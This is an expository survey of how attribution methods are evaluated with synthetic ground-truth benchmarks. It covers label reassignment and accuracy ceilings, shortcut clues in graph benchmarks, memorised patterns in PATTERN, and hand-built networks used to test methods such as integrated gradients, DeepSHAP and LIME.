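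In another experiment, Yang and Kim gave the scene network two clues by putting a dog in every picture of a bamboo forest and in no other scene. The network labelled 97% of these pictures correctly, and 78% after they removed the dogs. It evidently used the dog in some pictures, but the 97% alone could not show this, because a network that used only the bamboo could have scored the same.

Zhou and colleagues make this objection to benchmarks that add a new clue to photographs and leave the old ones intact. They retested a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background matched the animal in every image. Because a network was highly accurate when shown only the backgrounds, the dataset's creators had concluded that a correct map should mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on the dataset could be accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone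 and on both together.

### Reassigning the labels

Zhou and colleagues solve this problem by making the photographs' original features less predictive of the labels. They keep each photograph's original label with probability r and otherwise flip it to the other class. Then they insert a feature that follows the new label, such as a watermark on every image whose new label is positive. The watermark predicts the new label perfectly, while the original features predict it only as well as r allows.

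The highest accuracy that a network can expect without the inserted feature follows in a few lines. Suppose the network's answers match the original labels on a share q of the photographs. Where they match, the answer is right after reassignment with probability r, because that is how often the label stayed the same. Where they don't match, the answer is right with probability 1 − r, because the label may have flipped to agree with it. The expected accuracy is

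rq + (1 − r)(1 − q).

This is a straight line in q, so it is highest at one of the ends. At q = 1 it equals r and at q = 0 it equals 1 − r, so no network that ignores the inserted feature can expect more than

p* = max(r, 1 − r).

With r = 0.5 the ceiling is 50%, even for a network that recognises every bird. With r = 0.9 it is 90%.

For more than two classes, a table R gives the probability Rᵢⱼ that an image of class i receives the new label j. A network that predicts j for an image of class i is right with probability Rᵢⱼ, so its expected accuracy is at most the largest entry in the table. With six classes and every entry equal to 1/6, its expected accuracy is at most 1/6, as it is for the six shapes.

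The derivation makes no assumption about which clues the photographs contain. Domeniconi and colleagues had to anticipate and block every way their scenes could reveal the class. A random draw made after the photographs were taken breaks any connection between the class and the bird, branch, light or camera, including connections nobody has noticed. But it cannot remove a clue introduced with the inserted feature.

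### The same 95% with different ceilings

The ceiling applies to expected accuracy, and a network can beat it by luck on a finite test set. Each test label comes from its own random draw, so a network that ignores the feature has a chance of at most p* on each image. The probability that it gets at least k of N images right is therefore at most the tail of a binomial distribution:

Σₙ₌ₖᴺ C(N, n) (p*)ⁿ (1 − p*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ,

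where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n images from N.

Zhou and colleagues tested each network on 100 photographs from each of two species, so N = 200, and they looked for accuracies above 95%. With r = 0.5, the probability that a network gets at least 190 right without the inserted feature is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴. With r = 0.9 it is 0.8%, which is small but possible.

The accuracy also limits how many photographs the network can decide without the feature. Imagine two versions of each photograph, one with the feature for the positive class and one with the feature for the negative class. If the network gives both versions the same answer, the feature makes no difference there and the answer is right with probability at most p*. Let s be the share of photographs on which the answer does change with the feature. Even if the network is always right on those,

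accuracy ≤ s + (1 − s)p*, so s ≥ (accuracy − p*) / (1 − p*).

The table applies both formulas to a network with 190 correct answers out of 200. The last column uses 95% as the network's true accuracy.

| r | Most correct answers to expect without the feature | Chance of 190 or more without the feature | Smallest share of photographs on which the feature decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 90% |
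| 0.8 | 160 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 75% |
| 0.9 | 180 | 0.8% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 190 | 58% | 0% |

An accuracy of 95% can thus be overwhelming evidence that a network uses the planted feature, or no evidence at all, depending on what a network could score without it, so the accuracy means little until someone also reports that ceiling. When the ceiling is low, even mediocre accuracy is strong evidence. With r = 0.5, a network that didn't use the feature would have less than one chance in 50,000 of getting at least 130 of the 200 photographs right. However, a network that got 130 right might use the feature to decide as few as 30% of them.

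The binomial calculation is for a single network. If someone trained 100 networks with r = 0.9, none of which used the feature, and kept those above 95%, they should expect to keep about one by luck. When Zhou and colleagues varied r, they trained 20 networks at each of six values from 0.5 to 1. All 120 scored above 95%, so the researchers did not have to select among them.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) measured the accuracy ceiling instead of deriving it. They took film reviews and online comments and invented special words that appear in none of the originals. In the simplest case, one word means label 0 and another means label 1. They added labelled examples containing these words to the original data, making each dataset 20% larger, and trained one network on the mixture and a control network on the originals alone. Then they tested both on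 new texts that all contained the special words.

The networks that had seen the mixture averaged over 99.9% on these texts, and their lowest score on any test set was 99.7%. The control networks could read the reviews well but scored 50%, which shows that the ordinary words did not help predict the new labels.

### Where the evidence may lie

A network can base its decision on the absence of a pattern, as one that detects only the pulse in Baer's example would, and this affects which region the guarantee covers. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, positive images have a watermark on the top edge and negative images have one on the bottom edge. A network that looks only at the top edge classifies an image as negative because that edge has no watermark, but a mask of the watermark at the bottom doesn't include the top edge.

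They therefore define the effective region of a manipulation as every part of the input that it changes, and the joint effective region as the union over all the manipulations in the dataset:

φ∪(x) = φ₁(x) ∪ … ∪ φ_L(x).

In the example, the region contains both edges for every image. If only positive images receive a watermark, the region also covers the same area in negative images, which have no watermark. The guarantee that an accurate network uses the inserted feature applies to this whole region.

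Yang and Kim cut their objects out along the edges, so a background with a dog-shaped hole still reveals a dog. Zhou and colleagues point out that a map marking everything except the dog could be correct for a network that uses this contour. Their joint region also removes this clue, because its outline is the same for every class.

Random placement enlarges the region. Zhou and colleagues put their watermark at a random spot inside a rectangle and count the whole rectangle as the region. By the same rule, if a shape can land anywhere in a picture, the joint region is practically the whole picture. Every map then falls inside it, so the test cannot fail. Benchmarks that let a pattern move freely, such as those by Domeniconi and colleagues and Baer and colleagues, prevent the network from using position, but they must also assume that the network decides from the pattern where it appears and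 not from its absence elsewhere.

That assumption is hard to check. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images from two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other holds a meaningless patch of lines. Their networks reached 99.99% accuracy, so they concluded that the predictions depend only on the digit block. To check this, they blanked out the meaningless block, and almost no predictions changed. But a network could answer "1" if there is a 1 anywhere and "0" otherwise. For an image of a 0, the lack of a 1 in the meaningless block is then part of its evidence. Blanking that block doesn't put a 1 there, so the network would pass the check while still depending on both blocks.

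The mixed data of Bastings and colleagues rule out one form of this. A network that had learned only the word for label 1 could not tell a review containing the word for label 0 from an ordinary review, so it would judge such reviews by sentiment and be right half the time. Its accuracy on the special texts would be about 75%. If it instead answered 0 whenever the word for label 1 was missing, it would fail on ordinary reviews, but the networks lost at most 0.6 percentage points there. The accuracies on special texts and ordinary reviews together show that the networks recognise both words.

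### What the guarantee leaves open

A tiny binomial probability shows that the network uses the region on some inputs, but not that it does so on all of them. With r = 0.5 and 95% accuracy, the feature may make no difference to the answer on up to 10% of the photographs. An attribution map explains a single input, and accuracy does not show whether that input is in the 10%.

High accuracy doesn't show which pixels the network uses either. Zhou and colleagues' watermark consists of the letters "IMG" and four random digits, and a network could detect the letter M and ignore the rest. In another of Bastings and colleagues' tasks, two special words appear in every test text and their order determines the label. They count both words as the ground truth, but the first one is enough to determine the label. They scattered single special words through the ordinary training texts, which gives the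 network a reason to check for the second word. But 100% accuracy on texts that all contain the pair doesn't show that the network checks.

Accuracy reveals more about what a network uses when it is measured separately for each kind of image. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, drew small black images that may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They checked the network's accuracy on each of the 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible combinations. In one task the label is 1 only if both boxes are present. A network that ignored the small box would still get nine of the 12 combinations right, but it would be wrong on every image with the large box but not the small one. Near-perfect accuracy on all 12 shows that the network's answer depends on both boxes and doesn't change with the letter. It doesn't show which pixels of a box the network uses.

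Accuracy depends on the network's answers, while attribution methods usually explain its scores. A network might give the right class a probability of 0.99 against one background and 0.70 against another. Both answers are right, but the background changed the output, and a faithful map should show that. Similarly, the objects pasted into Yang and Kim's images carry no information about the scene, yet removing them raised the scene network's confidence on 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly. Part of this increase may be because removing an object uncovers more of the scene. Still, the result weakens Domeniconi and colleagues' view that a map is definitely wrong if it includes background.

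For r above 0.5, the network may also rely on the original photograph. With r = 0.9, a network could follow the watermark on half of the photographs and judge the other half by the bird alone. Its expected accuracy would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95%, the same as a network that used only the watermark and misread it on one photograph in 20.

Zhou and colleagues tried to calculate how much credit the inserted feature should receive in such cases. They applied the Shapley rule to accuracy, treating the inserted feature and the rest of the photograph as two players. For a perfectly accurate network, the inserted feature's share is at least 1.5 − r, which is all of the credit at r = 0.5 and at least 60% at r = 0.9. At r = 1 the formula still assigns the feature at least half, even though a network could then be perfect without using it. This happens because the calculation measures how well the network's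 answers could be matched to labels given only the feature. Since the feature determines the label, the result is the network's full accuracy whether or not the network uses the feature. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this is "somewhat counter-intuitive" and leave open whether it is reasonable. The share reflects what the feature reveals about the label, which matches what an accurate network must use only when r is near 0.5.

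## The objection that an accurate network may use other evidence

When a watermark and the bird behind it both give away the label, a network can be perfectly accurate with either, and its accuracy doesn't reveal which one it uses. Critics of synthetic benchmarks think this problem goes well beyond watermarks. For many tasks, they argue, training produces just one member of a large Rashomon set. If L(M) measures how badly a model M predicts, M* is the best model and ε is a small tolerance, the set contains every model with

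L(M) ≤ L(M*) + ε.

High accuracy shows that a network belongs to this set, but not which member it is.

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, both equal 1 in one class and −1 in the other. For any w between 0 and 1, the model

f(x) = wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂

outputs exactly 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, so all these models are 100% accurate and equally confident. The gradient gives x₁ a score of w and x₂ a score of 1 − w, which is correct for each model. But if the makers of a benchmark planted x₁ and overlooked x₂, their mask covers only x₁, and for the model with w = 0 a perfectly faithful map looks like a complete failure. Only inputs in which the two features disagree would expose w, and this dataset has none.

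The objection arose soon after the benchmarks did. In *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) complained that the builders of benchmarks with known evidence assume a network cannot learn the objects the builders consider irrelevant. They wrote that a rigorous study should not assume that a network makes inferences the way people do.

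Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) add that comparing explanations with an ideal ground truth obscures differences between the models in a Rashomon set, a set of equally accurate models. Someone choosing among these models wants explanations that show how they differ. The ground-truth mask is the same for every model, so an attribution method that missed the differences could outscore one that found them.

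In a synthetic benchmark, the evidence a network uses can differ from the mask for four reasons. The data may contain a second clue, the network may rely on only part of the planted evidence, the data-generating procedure may leave a trace of the label, or the network may have memorised patterns that reappear in the test set.

### Two clues for one label

Zhang, Li and colleagues used a training set of two images, one per class, to demonstrate the first problem. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. They counted both objects in each image as ground truth, and the trained network labelled both images correctly. They then split each image in two, with the central object in one and the edge object in the other. The network was 100% accurate on the edge objects but only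 50% accurate on the central ones, so they concluded that it had learned to ignore the central objects.

Accuracy on two images is weak evidence, because a network that guessed at random would get both edge images right one time in four. The original 100% is training accuracy, and a network can fit two images without learning a general rule.

The results don't even show that the network ignored the central objects. For example, a network might add up a score and choose the second class if the total is positive. The central object contributes −1 in the first class and +1 in the second, the edge object contributes −3 or +3, and the network adds a constant of 2. The complete images score −2 and 6, and the edge objects alone score −1 and 5, so all four answers are right. The central objects alone score 1 and 3, so the network puts both in the second class and is right half the time. This network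 would produce the reported accuracies even though the central object changes its score in every image. The demonstration shows that a network can be accurate without needing everything planted in the images, but not how often this happens with thousands of varied images.

The dog-and-bird benchmark that Zhou and colleagues retested matters more, because its definition of a correct map relied on accuracy on the backgrounds alone. The model f shows why this check was too weak. If we set x₁ to zero, the output is (1 − w)x₂, which has the right sign for any w below 1. With w = 0.9, the model would be 100% accurate on x₂ alone, although x₁ supplies 90% of its output on ordinary inputs. Accuracy on one clue alone shows that the clue is enough for the network, but not whether the network also uses the other.

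Removing a feature can also give a misleading measure of its importance. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a function that returns true if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing one doesn't change the output, so a removal test would wrongly give that feature no importance.

### Part of the planted evidence

Even when a benchmark has a single clue, the network may need only part of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues ask how anyone could know whether a network that recognises squares uses the entire square, its straight lines or just its corners.

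Localisation scores can be misleading if the network uses only part of the pattern. Suppose the pattern is a square of 20 × 20 pixels and the network checks only a 5 × 5 patch in each corner. A faithful map marks those 100 pixels out of the 400 in the mask, so its relevance mass accuracy is 1.00 and its soft recall is 0.25. A map that fills the whole square misrepresents this network but scores 1.00 on both, so mass accuracy does not distinguish the two maps and soft recall ranks the unfaithful one higher.

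Researchers have found examples of this in graph benchmarks. A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. To build a benchmark, researchers plant a motif, a small arrangement of linked nodes, in a larger random graph. Attribution methods then score the nodes or links. Tortorella (2025) lists the usual steps, which include training the network to high test accuracy before comparing the scores with the motifs.

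*GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes a network that was 99.64% accurate on a benchmark of this kind. The researchers generated graphs that the network strongly associated with each class, looked for features these shared with the correct motif, and used them to guess a simpler rule that the network might be following. They then tested the guess with other motifs that obeyed the rule. For the class House-X, they built eight such motifs that belonged in the class Others, and the network was highly likely to label all of them House-X. Such motifs must have been rare in the test data, or the network could not have scored 99.64%.

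Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, made the general case against judging explanations of graph networks by planted motifs. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists four of the pitfalls they identified:

- Bias term: a network can learn to recognise one class and give every other graph the second label by default, so nothing in those graphs explains the second label.
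- Redundant evidence: the data can contain more evidence than the network needs, so the network may rely on only some of it.
- Trivial explanation: a very crude method can recover the motif, so finding it proves little.
- Architecture mismatch: the design of the network may not suit the rule that the makers had in mind.

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also warns that weak predictors, networks that have learned the task badly, may be using an entirely different rationale. High accuracy rules out only this last problem. A trivial explanation isn't a fault of the network, which may be using the motif as intended.

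*DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that Faber and Wattenhofer co-wrote, shows two of the pitfalls in practice. It introduces a graph network that can be converted into small decision trees after training, so that a person can read its rules directly. In one benchmark, graphs contain either a house-shaped motif or a ring of five nodes, and the network must tell the two classes apart. The converted network had learned only the house. In another benchmark, Tree-Cycle, the network must find the nodes that belong to rings attached to a tree. It did this by checking for neighbours with exactly two links, which doesn't require tracing the ring, though the mask covers the whole ring.

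Because these rules come from reading the network, they don't depend on any attribution method. But the network's unusual design favours short rules, so an ordinary graph network trained on the same data might learn something else.

### Traces left by the generator

In the house-and-ring benchmark, a network doesn't need to recognise either shape. The house has six links among its five nodes and the ring has five. A node's degree is its number of links, so one extra link adds 2 to the total degree of a graph, and in graphs of 25 nodes it raises the average from 2 to 2.08. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found that every graph with a ring averages 2 and every graph with a house averages 2.08, so comparing the average degree with a threshold is enough to classify every graph correctly.

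They found that average degree also separates the classes perfectly in two of the three other benchmarks they examined. In the remaining one, where the colour of the house determines the label, the average degrees of the two classes cover the same range.

They then trained three kinds of graph network, called GESN, GIN and GC, and all of them reached an accuracy of 1 on the test graphs. To find out which rule each had learned, they compared the attribution maps with the motif and with a second mask, made up of the nodes that raise the average degree. The scores for the house-and-ring benchmark are AUC-ROC values, for which chance is 0.5:

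| Network | Integrated gradients, motif mask | Integrated gradients, degree mask | CAM, motif mask | CAM, degree mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN | 1.000 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |

Integrated gradients would look excellent if tested on GIN with the motif mask, but mediocre if tested on GESN. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GIN and GC used the motif to solve the task, while GESN used degree.

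Their reading is plausible for GESN, whose maps match the degree mask perfectly under both methods. It fits GC poorly, because GC's maps also match the degree mask better than they match the motif. The argument is also circular, because it relies on attribution methods to discover what the networks use. But counting links is enough to confirm the overlooked clue, without an attribution map.

An unintended clue can also make a bad method look good. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao, 2023) describes MixMotif, a benchmark whose makers can control how strongly each motif is correlated with a type of background graph. An accurate network should concentrate on the motif when the two are independent, but it can learn the background instead when they are correlated. Zhao trained a network on such biased data to see whether attribution methods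 would reveal the bias. PGExplainer, a method that trains a second network to pick out the important links, produced much the same maps for the biased network as for the unbiased one, and both agreed closely with the motifs. This isn't proof of an error, because nobody knows the correct maps for the biased network. But scoring PGExplainer against the motifs would have given it high marks on both networks, including the one it apparently misrepresented.

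### Patterns the network has seen before

PATTERN is a widely used benchmark for graph networks. Each example is a random host graph with a smaller random graph, the pattern, planted in it, and the network must identify which nodes belong to the pattern. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory*, point out that the generator draws only 100 patterns and uses each one in 100 training graphs and 20 test graphs. Only the host graph and its links to the pattern are new each time.

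A simple lookup program, with no trained model, collects the 100 patterns from the training labels and searches each test graph for copies. The score is class-weighted accuracy, the average of the accuracy on pattern nodes and the accuracy on host nodes, so labelling every node as host gives 50%. The lookup scored 96.6% on the official test graphs, higher than any published network, but 50.6% on graphs with newly drawn patterns.

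Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also retrained five published networks and tested them both ways:

| Method | Official test graphs (%) | New patterns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of training patterns | 96.6 | 50.6 |
| PPGT | 90.7 | 82.4 |
| GRASS | 90.4 | 81.9 |
| CKGConv | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| GRIT | 87.2 | 85.7 |
| GatedGCN-PE | 86.7 | 86.2 |
| Logistic regression on link counts | 86.6 | 86.3 |

The two networks that scored highest on the official test scored lowest on new patterns. The new patterns might have been harder, for example because of their size. To check this, the researchers generated graphs with the training patterns and paired each with a graph containing a new pattern of the same number of nodes. PPGT and GRASS each scored 8.1 percentage points lower on the new patterns.

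They traced the cause most carefully for CKGConv. When they trained it on graphs that reused a different set of 100 patterns, it again did better on the patterns it had seen. This happened with each of three sets. When every training and validation graph had a new pattern, the advantage disappeared.

The study tests no attribution method, but it shows that a high score on unseen graphs can partly reflect memorised patterns. This does not necessarily undermine the mask, because a network that recognises a familiar pattern is still responding to the planted nodes. A map that marks those nodes therefore marks the right location. But a network that has memorised all 100 patterns might identify one from a few distinctive nodes, and the mask would then include nodes the network does not need.

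The bottom row of the table is arguably more troubling for someone relying on accuracy. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, reached 86.6% from counts of links around each node, without learning any pattern. Pattern nodes link to the whole host graph at the rate that host nodes link only within their own part of it, so the number of links separates most of the nodes. An accuracy of 86% is far above the 50% that comes from labelling every node as host, but a network can reach it without recognising the pattern's internal structure. A network's accuracy should therefore be compared with what a model can reach without that structure.

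### Accurate models that disagree about the reasons

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how much SHAP scores differ between models that make the same predictions. The study used 24 tabular datasets from fields such as healthcare, finance and criminal justice. On each dataset, Thackshanaramana trained logistic regression and four types of model that combine many decision trees, using three random seeds, for a total of 360 models. The comparison included only the test cases on which all five types gave the same answer, which were 68.3% of test cases on average. Thackshanaramana compared the models' SHAP scores two models at a time by rank correlation, which is 1 when two models rank the features identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

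In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5. Pairs of tree models had an average correlation of 0.68, while pairs of a tree model and logistic regression averaged 0.42. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the top three features differed. In a further experiment that included neural networks, two networks of the same kind had a correlation below 0.5 in 34.4% of cases, compared with 10.0% for two tree models and 6.7% for two linear ones.

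These numbers support the Rashomon argument in general, but they transfer poorly to synthetic benchmarks. The five types of model had average accuracies between 0.79 and 0.83, which leaves far more room for different rules than 99% does. The tables also contain many related columns, whereas a good synthetic benchmark has a single clue. Thackshanaramana also has to trust SHAP to conclude that the models differ, and computed it with one algorithm for the tree models and a different, approximate one for logistic regression, so some of the gap between them may come from the algorithms.

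To rule out random variation in training, Thackshanaramana compared pairs of XGBoost models, a popular kind of tree model, trained on the same data with different random seeds. Their correlation was 1.000, against 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. This experiment is weaker than it looks, because XGBoost's default settings leave the seed almost nothing to change, so the two models in each pair were probably identical. The 34.4% for neural networks is more relevant to attribution benchmarks, because neural networks do vary from one training run to the next.

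### What careful design removes

Defenders of synthetic benchmarks can accept nearly all of this objection and reply that it is an argument against badly designed datasets. If the single-cue argument holds for a dataset, all models in the Rashomon set depend on the planted evidence and can differ only in how they use it.

Randomised labels remove second clues like the one in the dog-and-bird images, and balanced backgrounds deal with the problem in MixMotif. Drawing a new pattern for every training graph removed CKGConv's advantage on PATTERN. Graph researchers have also built benchmarks to replace the older ones. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* comes with a generator designed to avoid redundant evidence and motifs that a random guess can find, and the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* includes the infection, community and saturation benchmarks.

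Benchmark makers can also test simple models that cannot recognize the planted evidence. A threshold on average degree would have quickly shown that the house-and-ring benchmark can be solved without recognizing the planted shapes, and logistic regression on link counts gives a baseline for interpreting scores on PATTERN. For time series, a similar test could use a classifier that sees only the mean and variance of each series. If the simple model does well, a network could also do well without using the planted evidence.

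The critics' evidence is also limited. It comes from two training images, graphs whose motifs let a network predict the label by counting links, and models that are wrong about one time in five. None of these studies shows a network that ignores the planted shape yet reaches 99% accuracy on new images with a single shape, shared backgrounds and random placement.

Some traces remain despite careful design because adding the evidence also creates them. The house has one more link than the ring, for example, so randomising the labels or balancing the backgrounds wouldn't remove the difference. A designer who noticed it could add a link at a random place in every ring graph to equalise the average number of links. Whether such a trace misleads anyone depends on the mask. A network that counts links throughout the graph may get its answer from nodes far from the house, and a correct map would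 then lie mostly outside the mask.

A network that uses only part of the evidence is harder to rule out. Test data can include near misses, such as squares with a missing corner, and label them as a separate class. A network that accepts anything with three corners would then misclassify them, which would lower its accuracy. But near misses test only for the fragments that their designer thought of, and the House-X researchers had to study the trained network to learn which wrong motifs to try.

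Fontanesi and colleagues recommend training several networks of different designs. If one attribution method beats another on all of them, the result is less likely to come from a rule peculiar to one network. But the networks may still all rely on the easiest fragment of the pattern. Training them longer doesn't help, because a network that recognises every square by its corners already makes no errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore stopped training networks for this purpose and set the weights by hand.

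## Fixing the evidence by building the network or intervening on it

Some researchers set a network's weights by hand, so they know what the network responds to. Others keep the trained network and measure how its output changes when they alter its inputs. Both groups hold that the model ground truth has to be made or measured. Similarly, Sarpong and Commey value Bastings and colleagues' test with special words because the tester first verifies that the trained model uses the words.

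### A network assembled by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues call their hand-built networks and the accompanying artificial images AttributionLab. The main task is to name the most common colour in an image. Each image for this task has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). Each pixel in a patch has an even chance of taking the patch's colour or staying grey.

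The network recognises colours with ordinary ReLU units. One small circuit checks whether an integer x is greater than n:

Tₙ(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − n) − ReLU(x − n − 1))

It outputs 1 if x is greater and 0 if it is not. Subtracting one such circuit from another gives a detector for a single integer:

Eₙ(x) = ReLU(Tₙ₋₁(x) − Tₙ(x))

For example, the detector for 5 subtracts T₅ from T₄. If x is 4, both circuits output 0, and if x is 6, both output 1, so the difference is 0 either way. Only x = 5 makes T₄ output 1 while T₅ outputs 0.

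A pixel's colour consists of three integers, so a colour detector combines three of these units. For the orange with RGB value (255, 127, 0), it is

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(E₂₅₅(r) + E₁₂₇(g) + E₀(b) − 2).

The sum reaches 3 only if all three values match, so the output is 1 for this exact orange and 0 for every other colour.

Convolutional layers then count the detections. With every weight set to 1, the first layer adds up small blocks of the grid, and later layers add up those sums until one total per colour remains. Trained networks rarely have such uniform weights, so Zhang, Li and colleagues also made a version in which several filters with uneven weights cover the same block. A further layer combines the filters so that their weights on each pixel still add up to 1. The network then turns the totals into probabilities with softmax, the usual last step of a classifier.

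The networks are moderate in size. One, which counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30, has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. For comparison, ResNet-8, a small conventional image network, has 10 layers and 1,227,594 parameters.

### Why each coloured pixel counts equally

Adding a pixel of a given colour raises that colour's total by one, regardless of the pixel's position or the rest of the image. The reference map therefore assigns 1 to each pixel of the winning colour, −1 to each pixel of the other three colours and 0 to the background.

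Because the total is a plain sum, different definitions of importance give the same result. Removing a pixel lowers the total by one no matter which other pixels are present, so its Shapley value is also one. Integrated gradients gives the pixel the same credit if the baseline is the background colour. A different definition of importance therefore can't explain why a method gets the totals wrong.

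The equality doesn't carry over to the probabilities. Let n₁ be the total of the winning colour, p₁ its probability, and nₖ and pₖ those of a losing colour. The effects of a small increase in each total on p₁ are

∂p₁/∂n₁ = p₁(1 − p₁) and ∂p₁/∂nₖ = −p₁pₖ.

Since 1 − p₁ is the sum of the three losing probabilities, a winning pixel matters as much as one pixel of each losing colour combined. If one losing colour has ten more pixels than another, each of its pixels has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the effect on p₁. Zhang, Li and colleagues applied integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, to these probabilities. A map that put nearly all its negative scores on the losing colour with the most pixels would describe the probabilities correctly, but it would lose soft recall against a reference that gives −1 to all three losing colours. The reference is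 therefore more reliable for the location and sign of the evidence than for how much each pixel matters.

### A test that can only fail a method

Developers usually offer an attribution method for a whole class of networks, F, without restricting it to one. Zhang, Li and colleagues call a method A faithful for the class if its faithfulness M reaches a threshold γ on every member:

M(A, f) ≥ γ for all f in F.

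A single network on which the method falls short refutes this claim, but a pass on one network leaves all the others untested. The refutation holds only if the built network belongs to F, so they kept to conventional layers and sizes. They measure M by the F1 score of soft precision and soft recall and mostly set the threshold γ to 0.5, a convention that isn't always demanding. A uniform map has perfect soft recall, so at γ = 0.5 it would pass whenever the coloured pixels fill at least a third of the image.

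Integrated gradients passed when its baseline was the true background colour (20, 20, 20) and failed when it was black (0, 0, 0), the default in many applications. Background pixels match the grey baseline, so they get no score, but they differ from black by 20 in each channel. Zhang, Li and colleagues also gave their colour detector extra channels that respond to any unexpected colour and feed into the counter at random, to imitate how trained networks react to unfamiliar inputs. Black activates these channels. Occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the change in output, also failed with black and passed with grey.

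DeepSHAP found the coloured pixels and passed when the researchers ignored the sign of its scores. But it often got the sign wrong, so it failed when they compared positive and negative scores separately. They concluded that it doesn't reliably show the direction of a contribution. However, they ran it with the same black baseline that had distorted the results of integrated gradients, which may have caused some of the errors. In the white-pixel task, where black is the true background, DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and LRP had near-perfect precision and recall on almost every image, but that task contains no negative evidence, so it can't test whether a method gets signs right.

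LIME gives every pixel in a segment of the image the same score, so its result depended on the algorithm that divides the image into segments. It failed at γ = 0.5 with Felzenszwalb and at γ = 0.6 with Quickshift, but passed at both levels with SAM, a neural network trained to outline objects. Grad-CAM passed on positive evidence, the only kind it is designed to show, after the researchers blurred the reference to suit its coarse grid.

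### Two built networks that always agree

Setting the weights by hand also lets a researcher solve one task in two ways and compare the attribution maps. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, did this with LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. The task is to decide whether a string contains *a* followed by *b*, *b* by *c*, *c* by *d*, or *d* by *c*, with any letters in between. For example, "aacb" qualifies because an *a* comes before the *b*. Two of the networks classify every string correctly. One keeps counters of the letters and pairs it has seen, and the other simulates a finite-state machine, whose current state summarises everything read so far.

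Hao tested five attribution methods by repeatedly deleting the letter with the highest score, recomputing the map each time, until no qualifying pair remained. A good map needs few deletions. The figures are the average share of the string deleted over 100 strings:

| Method | Counter network (%) | State-machine network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
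| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random scores | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on one network and was hardly better than chance on the other. The two networks give identical answers, so their accuracy could not have revealed this difference. Hao also built a network that checks whether a string has more a's than b's and another that predicts the next closing bracket. Every method failed on at least one of the four networks, and the only full matches with Hao's expectations were integrated gradients and gradient × input on the a-and-b task.

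Some of these failures come from how a method "removes" a letter. Occlusion replaces the letter with zeros, which reset the state-machine network to its starting state and erase the effect of every letter before it. If occlusion zeroes the c in "aacb", the network has only the b left to process after the reset, so its answer changes and the c gets a score although it belongs to no qualifying pair. Occlusion correctly measured the effect of the zeros, but in this network zeroing a letter is not the same as leaving it out.

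### Whether built networks resemble trained ones

Hao gave the LSTMs' gates, which act as switches, very large weights so that their values were close to exactly zero or one. This extreme setting may itself produce failures that a trained network wouldn't. In the a-and-b task, Hao found that LRP gave scores of zero to any opening stretch with equally many a's and b's in 22.0% of test strings when the constant that fixes the gates was 7, and in 99.8% when it was 12. The network was 100% accurate at both settings.

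*XAI-Units* compares hand-built networks with ordinary trained ones on the same tasks. It measures the mean squared error between a method's scores and the expected scores, so lower is better. In the task with conflicting features, one feature can cancel another. In the OR task, the output is true if any input is true.

| Method | Conflict, built | Conflict, trained | OR, built | OR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
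| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Gradient × input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| LIME (lasso) | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.059 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.352 | 0.180 |
| The network's own error | 0.000 | 0.160 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

On the conflict task, integrated gradients performs much worse than Shapley value sampling on the built network and slightly better on the trained one. The paper suggests that in the built network, the cancelling feature pushes a ReLU unit to zero, where its gradient vanishes, so both features receive zero attribution. A trained network probably spreads the cancellation over many units, some of which keep a gradient. On the OR task, the error of gradient × input is about 50 times larger on the built network than on the trained one.

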